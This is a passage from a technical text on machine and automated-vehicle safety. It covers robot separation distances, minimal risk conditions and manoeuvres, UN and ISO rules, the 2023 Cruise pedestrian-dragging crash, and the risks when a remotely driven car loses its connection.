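A sensor that detects only larger objects requires a much larger separation distance. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) calculates this distance for a camera system above a robot, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and a position uncertainty of 50 millimetres. If the system reliably detects anything at least 55 millimetres thick, it can detect an upper arm, so only the forearm and hand can get through unnoticed, and the distance is 973 millimetres. If the threshold is 70 millimetres, the system may miss the whole arm, and the distance rises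 to 1,450 millimetres. Adding 0.3 seconds to the response time would increase the distance by about as much.

ISO also limits the formula to people aged 14 and over, and excludes running, jumping and falling. Those limits are reasonable for a factory, but nobody can use these distances to justify putting a robot arm in a home with small children. The robot standard excludes household robots as well.

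The 2024 edition closes some gaps in the old one. Markus Erdorf, a safety consultant at the sensor maker Leuze, told Controls, Drives & Automation (*New guidelines for safer sensor positioning*, 2025) that the old edition did not really account for people reaching under a light curtain. Designers must now allow for this reach in their calculations. The maximum height of the lowest beam has also dropped from 300 to 200 millimetres above the floor, to keep people from crawling underneath.

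### Why the stop signal bypasses the neural network

Stopping the arm through the computer that runs the neural network would take longer, although the network could perhaps use its camera images to choose a path that keeps the casting clear of the bin wall. After the light curtain's signal arrives, the network first has to finish processing the current image and compute a new command. If this adds 0.15 seconds, T rises to 0.50 seconds and the distance before supplements rises to 1,600 × 0.50 = 800 millimetres. Adding the 128 millimetres for reaching through gives 928 millimetres.

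If the light curtain stays 700 millimetres from the arm's working area, a hand that reaches 128 millimetres through it before triggering it has 572 millimetres left to travel. The hand enters the working area 0.36 seconds later, and the arm keeps moving for another 0.14 seconds after that.

An extra 240 millimetres of floor is a nuisance, but many factories could spare it. The more serious problem is that 0.15 seconds is a typical delay, while the formula requires the longest delay that can reasonably occur. A safety controller has a specified maximum response time, but a general-purpose computer running a large network may occasionally stall because it is overheating or another program is using the processor. A single stall of 0.6 seconds would raise T to 0.95 seconds and the distance to 1,520 millimetres before supplements.

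The network would also use up part of the permitted failure rate. If the rest of the stop path has the same failure rate as the maintenance door's, 2.11 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the network could fail to stop the arm no more than about once in 145 years of continuous operation and still meet PL d. There is no accepted way to show that a large network meets this limit, and running it long enough to measure such a low failure rate would take far too long.

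The stop signal normally takes a separate route through the safety controller. The robot's motion controller, which runs conventional software, then brakes the arm along its path, and the drives remove the torque if the braking fails. The network may keep sending commands, but the robot no longer carries them out.

If a gentler stop is worth the extra space, the safety controller can give the network a fixed 0.15 seconds to start slowing the arm and then trigger the protective stop regardless. The curtain still has to be 240 millimetres further away, but the delay now has an upper limit that does not depend on the network.

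Even when the stop path bypasses the network, the network still affects the calculation. An arm's braking time depends on its speed, its load and how far it is stretched out. Pilz says that designers measuring T on a new machine should use the highest of ten measurements. If a programmed arm repeats the same movements all day, an engineer can find the worst point of the cycle and measure there. A learned controller may produce a different movement for every casting, including one that no engineer measured.

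The remedy is to limit what the network can command. The current robot standard, ISO's *Robotics*, has separate clauses on limiting stopping time and stopping distance. A robot with these functions has to move slowly enough to stop within the set limit at any moment, whatever path the network commands. The designer can then use that limit in the formula.

The limits matter even more without a fence, when the arm itself may be moving towards the person. For this case the 2024 edition adds a term for the movement of the hazard. As Pilz gives it, the term is

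S_M = v₀ × T − (d/2) × t_m² + (a/2) × t_c²

where v₀ is the arm's speed at the start, d its deceleration, t_m the braking time, a its possible acceleration and t_c the response time of the safety controls. The last part allows for an arm that is still speeding up while the safety system reacts.

Suppose the arm approaches the worker at a steady 1,500 mm/s, so a is zero. The controls take 0.10 seconds to respond, and the arm brakes evenly over the remaining 0.25 seconds, which means d is 6,000 mm/s². The arm travels 1,500 × 0.35 − 3,000 × 0.25², or about 340 millimetres, before it stops. The required distance before the other supplements grows from 560 to about 900 millimetres. A further delay of 0.15 seconds adds 465 millimetres instead of 240, because the worker and the arm both keep moving until the braking starts.

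## The minimal risk condition and how it differs from a safe state

The robot arm stops inside a fenced cell, where no vehicle will hit it, but an automated car stops wherever a fault or fog affects it, among people who expect it to keep moving. Stopping may be the car's best option and still leave its passengers in serious danger. The road-vehicle standards therefore use a second term, minimal risk condition (MRC), alongside safe state, but they differ on whether the two terms mean the same thing.

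### The definitions side by side

ISO 26262 narrows IEC 61508's concept of a safe state to cases of failure. It defines a safe state as an operating mode of an item, in case of a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk" (quoted in Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022, *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*). An item is a system or group of systems in the vehicle, such as the steering.

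The minimal risk condition (MRC) comes from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. The 2021 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, describes it as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash. At Level 3, the automated system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system must also cope with its own failures and with leaving its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to work.

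ISO 21448 has its own version, and so does BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary.

| Definition | Who acts | Must the vehicle stop? | Limit on the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state, ISO 26262 (2018) | Not stated | No | Risk must not be unreasonable |
| MRC, SAE J3016 (2021) | A user or the automated system | Yes | None |
| MRC, ISO 21448 (draft of 2021) | Not stated | No | None in the wording, but the draft equates the MRC with a safe state |
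| MRC, BSI (2023) | A human driver or the automated system | Yes | None |

The requirement to stop is fairly new. BSI's first version, from January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised" and did not mention stopping. By June, BSI had changed this to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk. J3016 changed similarly, as the wording in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) does not mention stopping either. Despite the name, the current definitions require the risk to be reduced but not minimal. Read literally, they cover a car that stops in the fast lane if driving on would have been riskier.

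The J3016 definition also covers only the risk of a crash. If a car stops in a smoke-filled tunnel and its passengers choke, that harm falls outside the definition. In 2022, BSI added "or other loss", which includes such harm.

ISO 26262 has a different gap. Its safe state applies only after a failure, so it does not cover a car that pulls over in fog with nothing wrong with it. Stolte and colleagues propose a broader definition, a state in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". By that definition, a car driving normally at 100 km/h can be in a safe state, although it is not in a minimal risk condition.

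### Least risk and acceptable risk

The main difference is between a comparison and a limit. Let R(a) be the risk of harm if the car chooses option a, including the risk on the way there, and let L be the highest risk that people accept. An option a* is minimal or safe under these conditions:

- minimal: R(a*) ≤ R(a) for every option a that the car still has
- safe: R(a*) ≤ L

Suppose a car on a motorway loses most of its steering. The chance of a serious crash is 1 in 500 if it stops in its lane, 1 in 100 if it tries to reach the shoulder, and 1 in 20 if it carries on to the next exit. Stopping in the lane carries the least risk, but if the accepted limit for such an event were 1 in 100,000, that risk would be 200 times the limit and the car would not be in a safe state. Conversely, a car parked at a well-lit kerb may be in a safe state, with a risk far below the limit, even though a car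 park around the corner would be safer.

ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, distinguishes a minimal risk condition (MRC) from a safe state. Stolte and colleagues conclude from it that the risk in an MRC may exceed the accepted level, in which case the MRC is not a safe state. The ISO 21448 draft treats the two as the same. Equating them makes some sense as a design requirement, because a manufacturer would have to show that every place where the car might stop is acceptable. It works badly as a description of a car that has already stopped, because it assumes what the manufacturer was supposed to show. Stolte and colleagues need the same assumption for their own example of a Level 4 car, and they say in a footnote that proving it for a given ODD requires further research.

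There is no agreed value for L, the threshold of accepted risk. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At some combination of distance and speed, the car passes from a safe state into one where it can only limit the damage, but the paper does not specify this boundary because there was no common definition of acceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, still use an accepted risk threshold without giving it a value.

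Reaching the MRC can also be dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car lost its radio link on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The simulation varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and the strategy was judged unsafe under the simulation's assumptions. The car would have ended up stable and stopped, but the vehicle behind might have hit it.

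### Classifying the response to a steering fault

Engineers often call a system fail-safe or fail-operational without saying exactly what they mean. Some use "fail-operational" for a system that works at full performance after a fault, and others for one that keeps just enough function to reach a safe stop. Stolte and colleagues separate these cases with two quantities. One is the system's operability o(f) after a combination of faults f:

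- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function
- o(f) = 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides its function
- o(f) = −1 if it is not in a safe state

The other is the performance still available, compared with the nominal performance that a fault-free system should provide.

Their example is a car without a mechanical link between steering wheel and road wheels. Two electric motors, A and B, move the steering rack. Motor A develops a fault, and a protective mechanism stops it from producing any torque, so that it cannot work against motor B. Suppose the specification calls for 10 newton-metres of torque, most of which the car needs only to turn its wheels while standing still. The fault's effect on the steering depends on motor B.

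| Torque available from motor B | Result | o(f) | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Nm | The steering does everything in its specification | 1 | Fail-operational |
| 6 Nm | The car steers safely on the move but cannot turn its wheels at a standstill | 1 | Fail-degraded |
| 0.5 Nm | Steering stops working; the car brakes to a halt where the risk is acceptable | 0 | Fail-safe |
| 0.5 Nm | Steering stops working; the car brakes to a halt where the risk is not acceptable | −1 | Fail-unsafe |

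In the last two rows, the car has the same fault and reacts the same way but stops in a different place in each. A car that stops in a motorway lane exactly as its designers intended can therefore be fail-unsafe.

The classification applies to each combination of faults rather than to the car as a whole. The steering may be fail-operational if motor A fails but fail-unsafe if both motors fail. To call a whole system fail-operational, an engineer would have to know every combination of faults that can occur, and a system with 20 distinct faults has about a million.

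A more awkward limit for learned controllers is that the taxonomy assumes a system without faults can always maintain a safe state. A car whose vision model overlooks a cyclist has no fault to put into f, so the taxonomy classifies it as fully operational while it drives toward the cyclist. Stolte and colleagues focus on ISO 26262 and leave the extension to the hazards covered by ISO 21448 for later work.

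### Attainable and expected minimal risk conditions

According to SAE International, a Level 4 MRC depends on the failure, the ODD and the operating conditions. It may be a stop in the current lane, a stop out of traffic, or a return to the depot. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, objects that this makes Level 4 a tautology, because the automated system always achieves an MRC if the MRC is whatever state it can still achieve.

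A driving system that can only stop in its own lane when the driver does not take over is the textbook example of Level 3. But if stopping in the lane counts as its minimal risk condition (MRC), the system reaches its MRC every time without human help, which is the definition of Level 4.

Smith proposes splitting the minimal risk condition (MRC) into an attainable MRC and an expected MRC. The attainable MRC is the state that the car can reach given the constraints of the automated system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected MRC is the state that it should reach given only the constraints of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, as if the automated system were working properly. He says the expected MRC must at least be a stop outside the active traffic lanes, unless the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it.

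He applies this distinction to three Level 4 cars that stop in a traffic lane. One has a broken driveshaft and cannot get to the shoulder. Another is caught in a blizzard that has made the road impassable for everyone. In both cases, stopping in the lane is the attainable and the expected MRC, so the automated system has worked as it should. The third car has hit a deer and lost critical sensors, so it can't detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the automated system has failed because the car can still move and there is a shoulder to stop on.

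Failure in this sense does not necessarily mean that the manufacturer is to blame, since even a careful manufacturer accepts that some failures will occur. But the manufacturer can no longer excuse a stop in traffic by pointing to a limitation that it designed into the car. If a car has no adequate backup power supply, for example, losing the main supply changes the attainable MRC but not the expected one.

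Current guidance mostly follows the attainable version. BSI gives the example of a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser distance sensor), whose MRC might be an immediate halt. Smith would call it a failure if the shuttle halted in a traffic lane with a clear kerb beside it. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for UN guidance, the vehicle is expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, but how it reaches that state can vary with the system's capabilities.

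Smith admits that it is hard to separate the automated system from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator could belong to either, and in a car designed from the start without a driver's seat, nearly everything serves the automated system. His distinction also does not account for the accepted limit. The car with the broken driveshaft has reached its expected MRC, but a lorry may still hit it.

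### When the system is too damaged to choose

A car can reach a minimal risk condition only if its automated system still works well enough to bring it there. For other cases, SAE International uses a separate term, the failure mitigation strategy. This is a function of the vehicle rather than the automated system, and it brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. It applies when a Level 3 user does not respond to a takeover request for a prolonged time, or when a catastrophic event disables the automated system, for example if the backup power fails after the main supply or if the computers fail.

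J3016 does not count the result as an MRC. Two cars can therefore stand in the same lane with their hazard lights flashing and pose the same risk to traffic, while only one is in an MRC because of how it came to stop. J3016 is itself inconsistent on this point, since one of its captions describes a complete power failure as ending in an MRC. The distinction could also distort safety records. An operator that reported only its MRCs would leave out the stops made by its most badly damaged cars.

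Brettin and colleagues make a similar distinction for the minimal risk manoeuvre, the driving that leads to an MRC. In their view, a car that stops without analysing its surroundings is not performing one, even if it happens to stop somewhere harmless. A remotely driven car that loses its connection can easily stop this way, especially if the remote operator was guiding it outside the automated system's ODD.

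### A tunnel, a level crossing and a quiet street

Suppose a Level 4 car loses its forward sensors in a road tunnel and stops in its lane. The tunnel has no shoulder, traffic moves at 80 km/h, and a bend limits the view to 60 metres. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 74 metres to stop, so she would hit the car at roughly 47 km/h. The car is in an MRC under J3016, but it is almost certainly not in a safe state. The automated system has also failed by Smith's test, because with working sensors it could have driven the car out of the tunnel. If a broken driveshaft had caused the stop instead, the system would have met expectations, even though the collision would be the same.

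Tunnels are on the map, so a car's designers can plan for them. CEDR, the organisation of European road authorities, includes tunnels among its use cases for sending automated vehicles information in advance, which could let a Level 3 car hand over to its driver in good time. Kröger and Brettin go further and suggest that a car should perhaps not drive where an emergency stop would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it can handle the driving there.

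A level crossing is worse because a train can't steer around the car. A train at 120 km/h that brakes at 0.8 m/s² needs about 700 metres to stop. A car standing on the rails is stable and stopped. But if it could have rolled another ten metres and cleared them, stopping there did not reduce the risk of a crash, so it has not reached an MRC.

A simple failure mitigation strategy could stop a car on a railway crossing. Suppose the computers fail at 30 km/h, when the front of a five-metre car is 8 metres before a danger zone 6 metres wide. If the car immediately brakes at 3 m/s², it travels 11.6 metres and stops with its front over the track. If it waits one second before braking, it stops with its rear almost a metre beyond the zone. A stopping function that has no information about the road cannot choose between these options. The driving system would have to supply instructions before it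 failed, much as in the design that Stolte and colleagues describe, where the normal driving software supplies an emergency path for a separate stopping system to follow.

On a quiet street with a 30 km/h limit, the same following driver needs about 18 metres to stop and can see the car from much further away. Stopping in the lane is an MRC and probably also a safe state. Kröger and Brettin also consider such stops less critical because speeds are lower and other drivers are used to stationary cars. Yet if a failed sensor caused the stop and the kerb was free, the automated system has still missed its expected MRC, even though the stop is probably not dangerous.

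A stop that is acceptable for a car's passengers can become dangerous to other people if conditions on the street change. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) lists a case in Austin in which an automated car reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew.

### Ranking the places to stop

The term "minimal risk condition" (MRC) covers both a stop in a hospital car park and a stop in the middle lane of a motorway, so it makes sense to rank the possibilities. Smith proposed a hierarchy that runs from a stop in place through an active lane, a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder and a parking lot to the entrance of a hospital emergency department. *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) argues that an automated system needs a hierarchy of MRCs because it can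 degrade in many ways. A car that has lost one of two power supplies might drive to the depot, while one whose sensors barely detect its surroundings might have to stop at once.

Such a ranking tells the car which stop to prefer, but not which stops are good enough. For that, as Kröger and Brettin report, Gyllenhammar and colleagues consider three factors together: how often the manoeuvres occur, how risky the position is, and how fast somebody resolves the situation. A simple way to combine them is to multiply:

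crashes per driving hour = stops per driving hour × crashes per hour at a standstill × hours until the car moves away

The figures below are invented, but they show how the factors trade off.

| | Stop in a motorway lane | Stop on the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Stops per driving hour | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Serious crashes per hour at a standstill | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Average time until the car moves away | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
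| Serious crashes per driving hour | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The lane stops are a tenth as common and last a quarter as long, yet they cause more than twice as many crashes. The manufacturer can reduce the number of crashes with better sensors, a backup system that reaches the shoulder more often, or a faster recovery service. The recovery service is not part of the car, so the same car could pass the test in a city with recovery crews nearby and fail it on a remote motorway.

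The product is an average over the whole fleet, so it can be low even when a particular stop is very dangerous. If a car stopped on a level crossing only once in 100 million driving hours, such stops would add at most 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour to the total, even if a train hit the car every time. A regulator might accept that rate for the fleet, but a car stopped on the rails would still be unsafe, and its passengers should still get out.

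## How an automated vehicle brings itself to a stop

An automated car reaches its minimal risk condition through a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), the last driving it does before it stops. The ISO standard for this manoeuvre, *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024), covers light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. Under the standard, the manoeuvre should stop the vehicle in the safest achievable way, which is often not the quickest.

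### From the trigger to the standstill

ISO lists three reasons for an automated car to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre: something in the car fails, the car is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD), or the driver does not take over when prompted. The car does not need the manoeuvre if it can handle a problem by pausing briefly within its ODD. The standard does not specify how a car should detect a failure or decide to begin the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes.

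A Level 3 car first prompts the driver to take over, and if she does, she continues driving. A Level 4 car has to work without a driver's help, so it immediately chooses a manoeuvre.

How an automated vehicle stops depends on the traffic and on which parts of the vehicle still work. An ISO standard distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the road shoulder. In a straight stop (type 1), the vehicle brakes without following the lane. In an in-lane stop (type 2), it also steers to stay between the lane markings. Part 1 of the standard, published in 2024, sets requirements and tests only for these two types. It classifies shoulder stops but leaves their requirements to Part 2.

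A straight stop needs the least equipment, but it works only if the car is slow or the road is nearly straight. Suppose a car enters a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres at 130 km/h, keeps its wheels straight and brakes at 4 m/s². If there are 0.8 metres between its side and the edge of the lane, it leaves the lane after 40 metres, just over a second later, and stops 13 metres off course. At 50 km/h, it would drift only 0.3 metres before stopping.

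The car may switch to another type of manoeuvre partway through, for example if the steering fails during an in-lane stop. Its collision avoidance runs in parallel, so a car that is braking gently because of a faulty sensor can still brake hard for a vehicle ahead. ISO allows the car to break traffic rules to reduce risk, for instance by stopping in a lane where stopping is illegal.

Once the car has stopped, it has to hold itself in place and show other drivers that it is stationary. The automated system is not allowed to resume normal driving by itself, even if the cause of the stop, such as fog, clears ten seconds later.

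Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, had a more detailed scheme for choosing a response. Its software ranked faults by how well the vehicle could still drive, according to an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

| Degraded state | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless malfunction | Carries on until the end of its shift |
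| 2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if needed, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | A malfunction that puts normal driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers clear of junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

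A car that has lost more of its abilities stops sooner and has fewer places to stop. The scheme covers only faults the car has detected.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that drive a car on motorways, and it sets specific requirements for the manoeuvre. When the system reaches a limit, it must ask the driver to take over. Within four seconds, it must make the request more insistent and add a warning the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat. If the driver still does not respond, the system may start the manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the initial request. It should brake at no more than 4 m/s² and must turn on the hazard lights as the manoeuvre starts. After a severe failure, the system may skip the wait and brake harder.

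The regulation is stricter about events the system can foresee, such as the end of the motorway. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there, even if the driver never responds.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, which cannot rely on a driver. Brettin and colleagues quote its definition of a minimal risk manoeuvre as one meant to minimise risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle "in a safe condition". The regulation equates this safe condition with a minimal risk condition, much as the draft of ISO 21448 does.

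The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the newest rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two parallel texts because the forum's members belong to two different treaties.

One text, UN Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the draft on 30 July 2026. The regulation becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, although individual countries can opt out. It therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

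The other text is a global technical regulation under a 1998 treaty whose parties include the United States and China. It takes effect only through each country's own rule-making (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group described both texts as relying less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars on the road and its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The drafters were still amending the fallback requirements shortly before the vote.

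This approach suits vehicles as different as a city shuttle and a motorway lorry, but it makes compliance harder to check. An inspector can easily time whether a car waits ten seconds, but has to use judgement to assess a safety case's argument that the wait is long enough for the driver to respond and short enough given the damage to the car.

### Half a kilometre on a motorway

Regulation 157 allows automated driving at up to 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, a car at that speed covers 361 metres in the ten seconds after the request. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes 36.1 ÷ 4 = 9 seconds and 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 metres, so the car stops 19 seconds and 524 metres after the request.

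| | Waiting for the driver | Braking | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 s | 9 s | Until someone moves the car |
| Distance | 361 m | 163 m | 0 m |
| What must work | Sensors, computer, steering, brakes, power supply, warnings to the driver | Sensors, computer, steering, brakes, power supply, hazard lights | Parking brake, hazard lights and their power supply |

The waiting period is the most demanding stage for the car, because a system that has just reported a problem has to keep driving at full speed for ten seconds and deal with anything that happens on the road. Suppose a fault cuts the range of the car's sensors to 80 metres. Even if the car brakes at 8 m/s², about as hard as most cars can on a dry road, it needs 81 metres to stop from 130 km/h, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act, so it would hit a stationary vehicle in its lane. A car with this fault has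 to slow down while it waits or skip the wait.

The designer therefore has to decide for each fault whether the car can still drive normally for ten more seconds. A car that has lost one of its two power supplies probably can, provided the other can run the steering and brakes alone.

The backup power supply also has to keep the hazard lights on after the vehicle stops. If the computers, steering and brakes draw 2 kilowatts on average, the 19-second manoeuvre uses about 11 watt-hours. Hazard lights that draw 40 watts use almost four times as much in an hour, which is a plausible wait for a recovery truck.

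A Level 4 car does not have to wait for a driver to take over, but it may cover much of the same distance reaching a better place to stop. At 100 km/h, two five-second lane changes cover 278 metres. Changing lanes also requires sensors that detect traffic approaching from behind, while stopping in the lane does not.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the street ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's when the Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

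Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines from the two firms' reports. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman steps into the crosswalk, and the car predicts that she will cross its lane |
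| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres from the point of contact |
| −0.25 s | The car starts to brake and steer away, at 31 km/h |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again with the woman underneath |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
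| 8.8 s | The car stands still |

Before the first impact, the car tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly. Their predicted paths pointed to a collision, but the planning software only checked whether either would get in the car's way. After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her as a pedestrian only intermittently. When the car finally braked, it was reacting to an unidentified object in its lane.

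The decision to pull over came from a second error. The software chose its response to a collision by estimating where the car had been hit, based on the object's last tracked position. The woman was so close to the front bumper that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was pointing towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact.

A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The software's response to a side collision was milder. It moved the car to the outermost lane to stop there, away from active traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it started moving towards a better place to stop. It dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

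Koopman notes that the car might have dragged the woman for up to 30 metres. Her body was holding the car back, which made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others. The software treated this mismatch as a fault in the car and stopped it. The perception software never identified her under the car, although a side camera showed her legs the whole time.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident, so the fallback scheme in the table of degraded states had nothing to respond to until the wheel speeds diverged. The case falls largely under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

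Exponent also concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to accept, because by Exponent's own calculation the car could have avoided all contact by braking 0.78 seconds beforehand, and the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that. Exponent thinks it unlikely that a human driver would have braked in time, but it also says that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

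The software had inferred a side impact in live traffic, and pulling over was a reasonable response to that, but the manoeuvre added to the woman's injuries. A minimal risk manoeuvre reduces risk only if the car's model of its surroundings is accurate. That model is least reliable just after a collision, when something may be too close for the sensors to detect.

Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without approval from Cruise's remote staff. The car started moving a twentieth of a second after stopping, and was already pulling over by the time the staff connected, within five seconds of the impact.

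Waiting for them would have added little risk. The previous section used an invented rate of 0.02 serious crashes per hour for a car standing in a motorway lane. At that rate, the risk of a serious crash during a 30-second wait is about 1 in 6,000. If being hit from behind and dragging a person are equally harmful, the car should move at once only if the chance that someone is underneath it is below 1 in 6,000. No perception system could justify that much confidence after the car has hit an unidentified object, and the threshold would be even lower on a slow city street.

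A rule against moving after an unexplained impact would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane after it hit a traffic cone. The rule would also need exceptions, for example for a car that comes to rest on a level crossing. Neither problem seems a strong reason to let a car move off immediately on an ordinary street.

Cruise also suffered, mainly because of how it handled the aftermath. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. In the meetings, Cruise's representatives played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but they did not mention it, and poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three meetings. On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The chief executive resigned, Cruise dismissed nine other executives, and it later laid off 24 per cent of its staff, as reported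 in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### When a remote driver loses the connection

Some cars have a driver who sits in an office and controls them over a mobile network, using screens, a steering wheel and pedals. If the connection drops, the car loses its driver without warning and no one else can take over. Many of these cars are designed to brake straight to a standstill when this happens.

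Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, ran the simulation mentioned in the previous section to find out how this affects the vehicle behind. They took about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another from drone recordings of a straight city street. In the simulation, the front vehicle braked immediately and the following driver reacted after a fixed delay. One version of this driver then braked steadily at 3.41 m/s², while the other adjusted its braking to the gap and speed, and often braked more gently. The ranges below cover both versions.

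| Reaction time of the following driver | Collisions if the front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions if it brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

Even the higher braking rate is well below that of an emergency stop. The collisions happen because drivers follow closely and don't expect the car ahead to brake when its radio link fails, since they can't see the failure as they could a red light or a child running into the road.

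When a car brakes more gently, the car behind needs a smaller gap to avoid hitting it. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h and brake equally hard, the follower needs a gap of 21 metres, which is the distance it covers if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car brakes half as hard as the follower, 4 metres is enough. But the front car then takes 57 metres to stop instead of 28, with nobody steering or watching the road, so it is more likely to leave its lane or hit something ahead.

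These percentages assume that the connection has failed and that somebody is following. The simulation does not estimate how often either happens, so the percentages are not crash rates. Many of the starting moments are successive video frames of the same two vehicles, all on one stretch of road. The simulated following driver cannot swerve and has no automatic emergency braking. Still, the result shows that a rear-end collision is a foreseeable consequence of the design, so a manufacturer has to deal with it.

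Existing driver assistance cannot take over from the remote driver. Automatic emergency braking acts only when a collision is imminent, and lane-keeping functions at Levels 1 and 2 need a person to supervise them. Researchers in Munich have proposed showing the remote driver the path the car would follow if the connection failed, so that the driver can keep that path clear. This protects people in front of the car but not the vehicle behind it.

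Brettin and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule, under which a person may drive a car remotely only where the car could perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection, using an on-board system built for that purpose. Their example is a robotaxi that reaches roadworks outside its ODD and calls a remote driver to take it through. If the connection fails halfway, the car has to rely on the automated system that could not handle the roadworks. Under their rule, the remote driver may not take the car into the roadworks unless the separate stopping system could perform the manoeuvre there.

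ISO 23793-1 instead treats the minimal risk manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system. That makes sense when a car is inside its operational design domain, but it leaves remotely driven cars without a fallback in the places where their automated systems need help.

The main advantage of the proposal is that safety depends on equipment in the car, which the manufacturer can test, instead of a mobile network it does not control. British guidance already recommends something similar, namely enough on-board automation to perform the manoeuvre when the connection fails. German rules for remote driving also require a minimal risk manoeuvre but do not specify what it must be able to do.

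The proposal would also make remote driving less useful. Companies often present remote driving as a way to get a car through situations that its software cannot handle, but the rule would forbid it in those where the car also cannot stop by itself. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that the stopping system would in effect be a Level 4 system, because nobody could take over if it ran into trouble. Its task would be much easier than a robotaxi's, since it would only have to stop the car. But it would still have to recognise other road users and choose a path around them, so it could misread a scene as the Cruise car did.

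## What triggers the move to a safe state

The Cruise car stopped dragging the pedestrian only because its software misclassified a mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault. A slightly more tolerant fault check would have let the car drive on.

The monitor watches the machine and decides when it should leave normal operation. It may react to a failed part, conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD), signs that a learned model is unreliable, or a person's command. Setting the monitor to miss fewer problems usually causes more false alarms, as with the hand detector's threshold.

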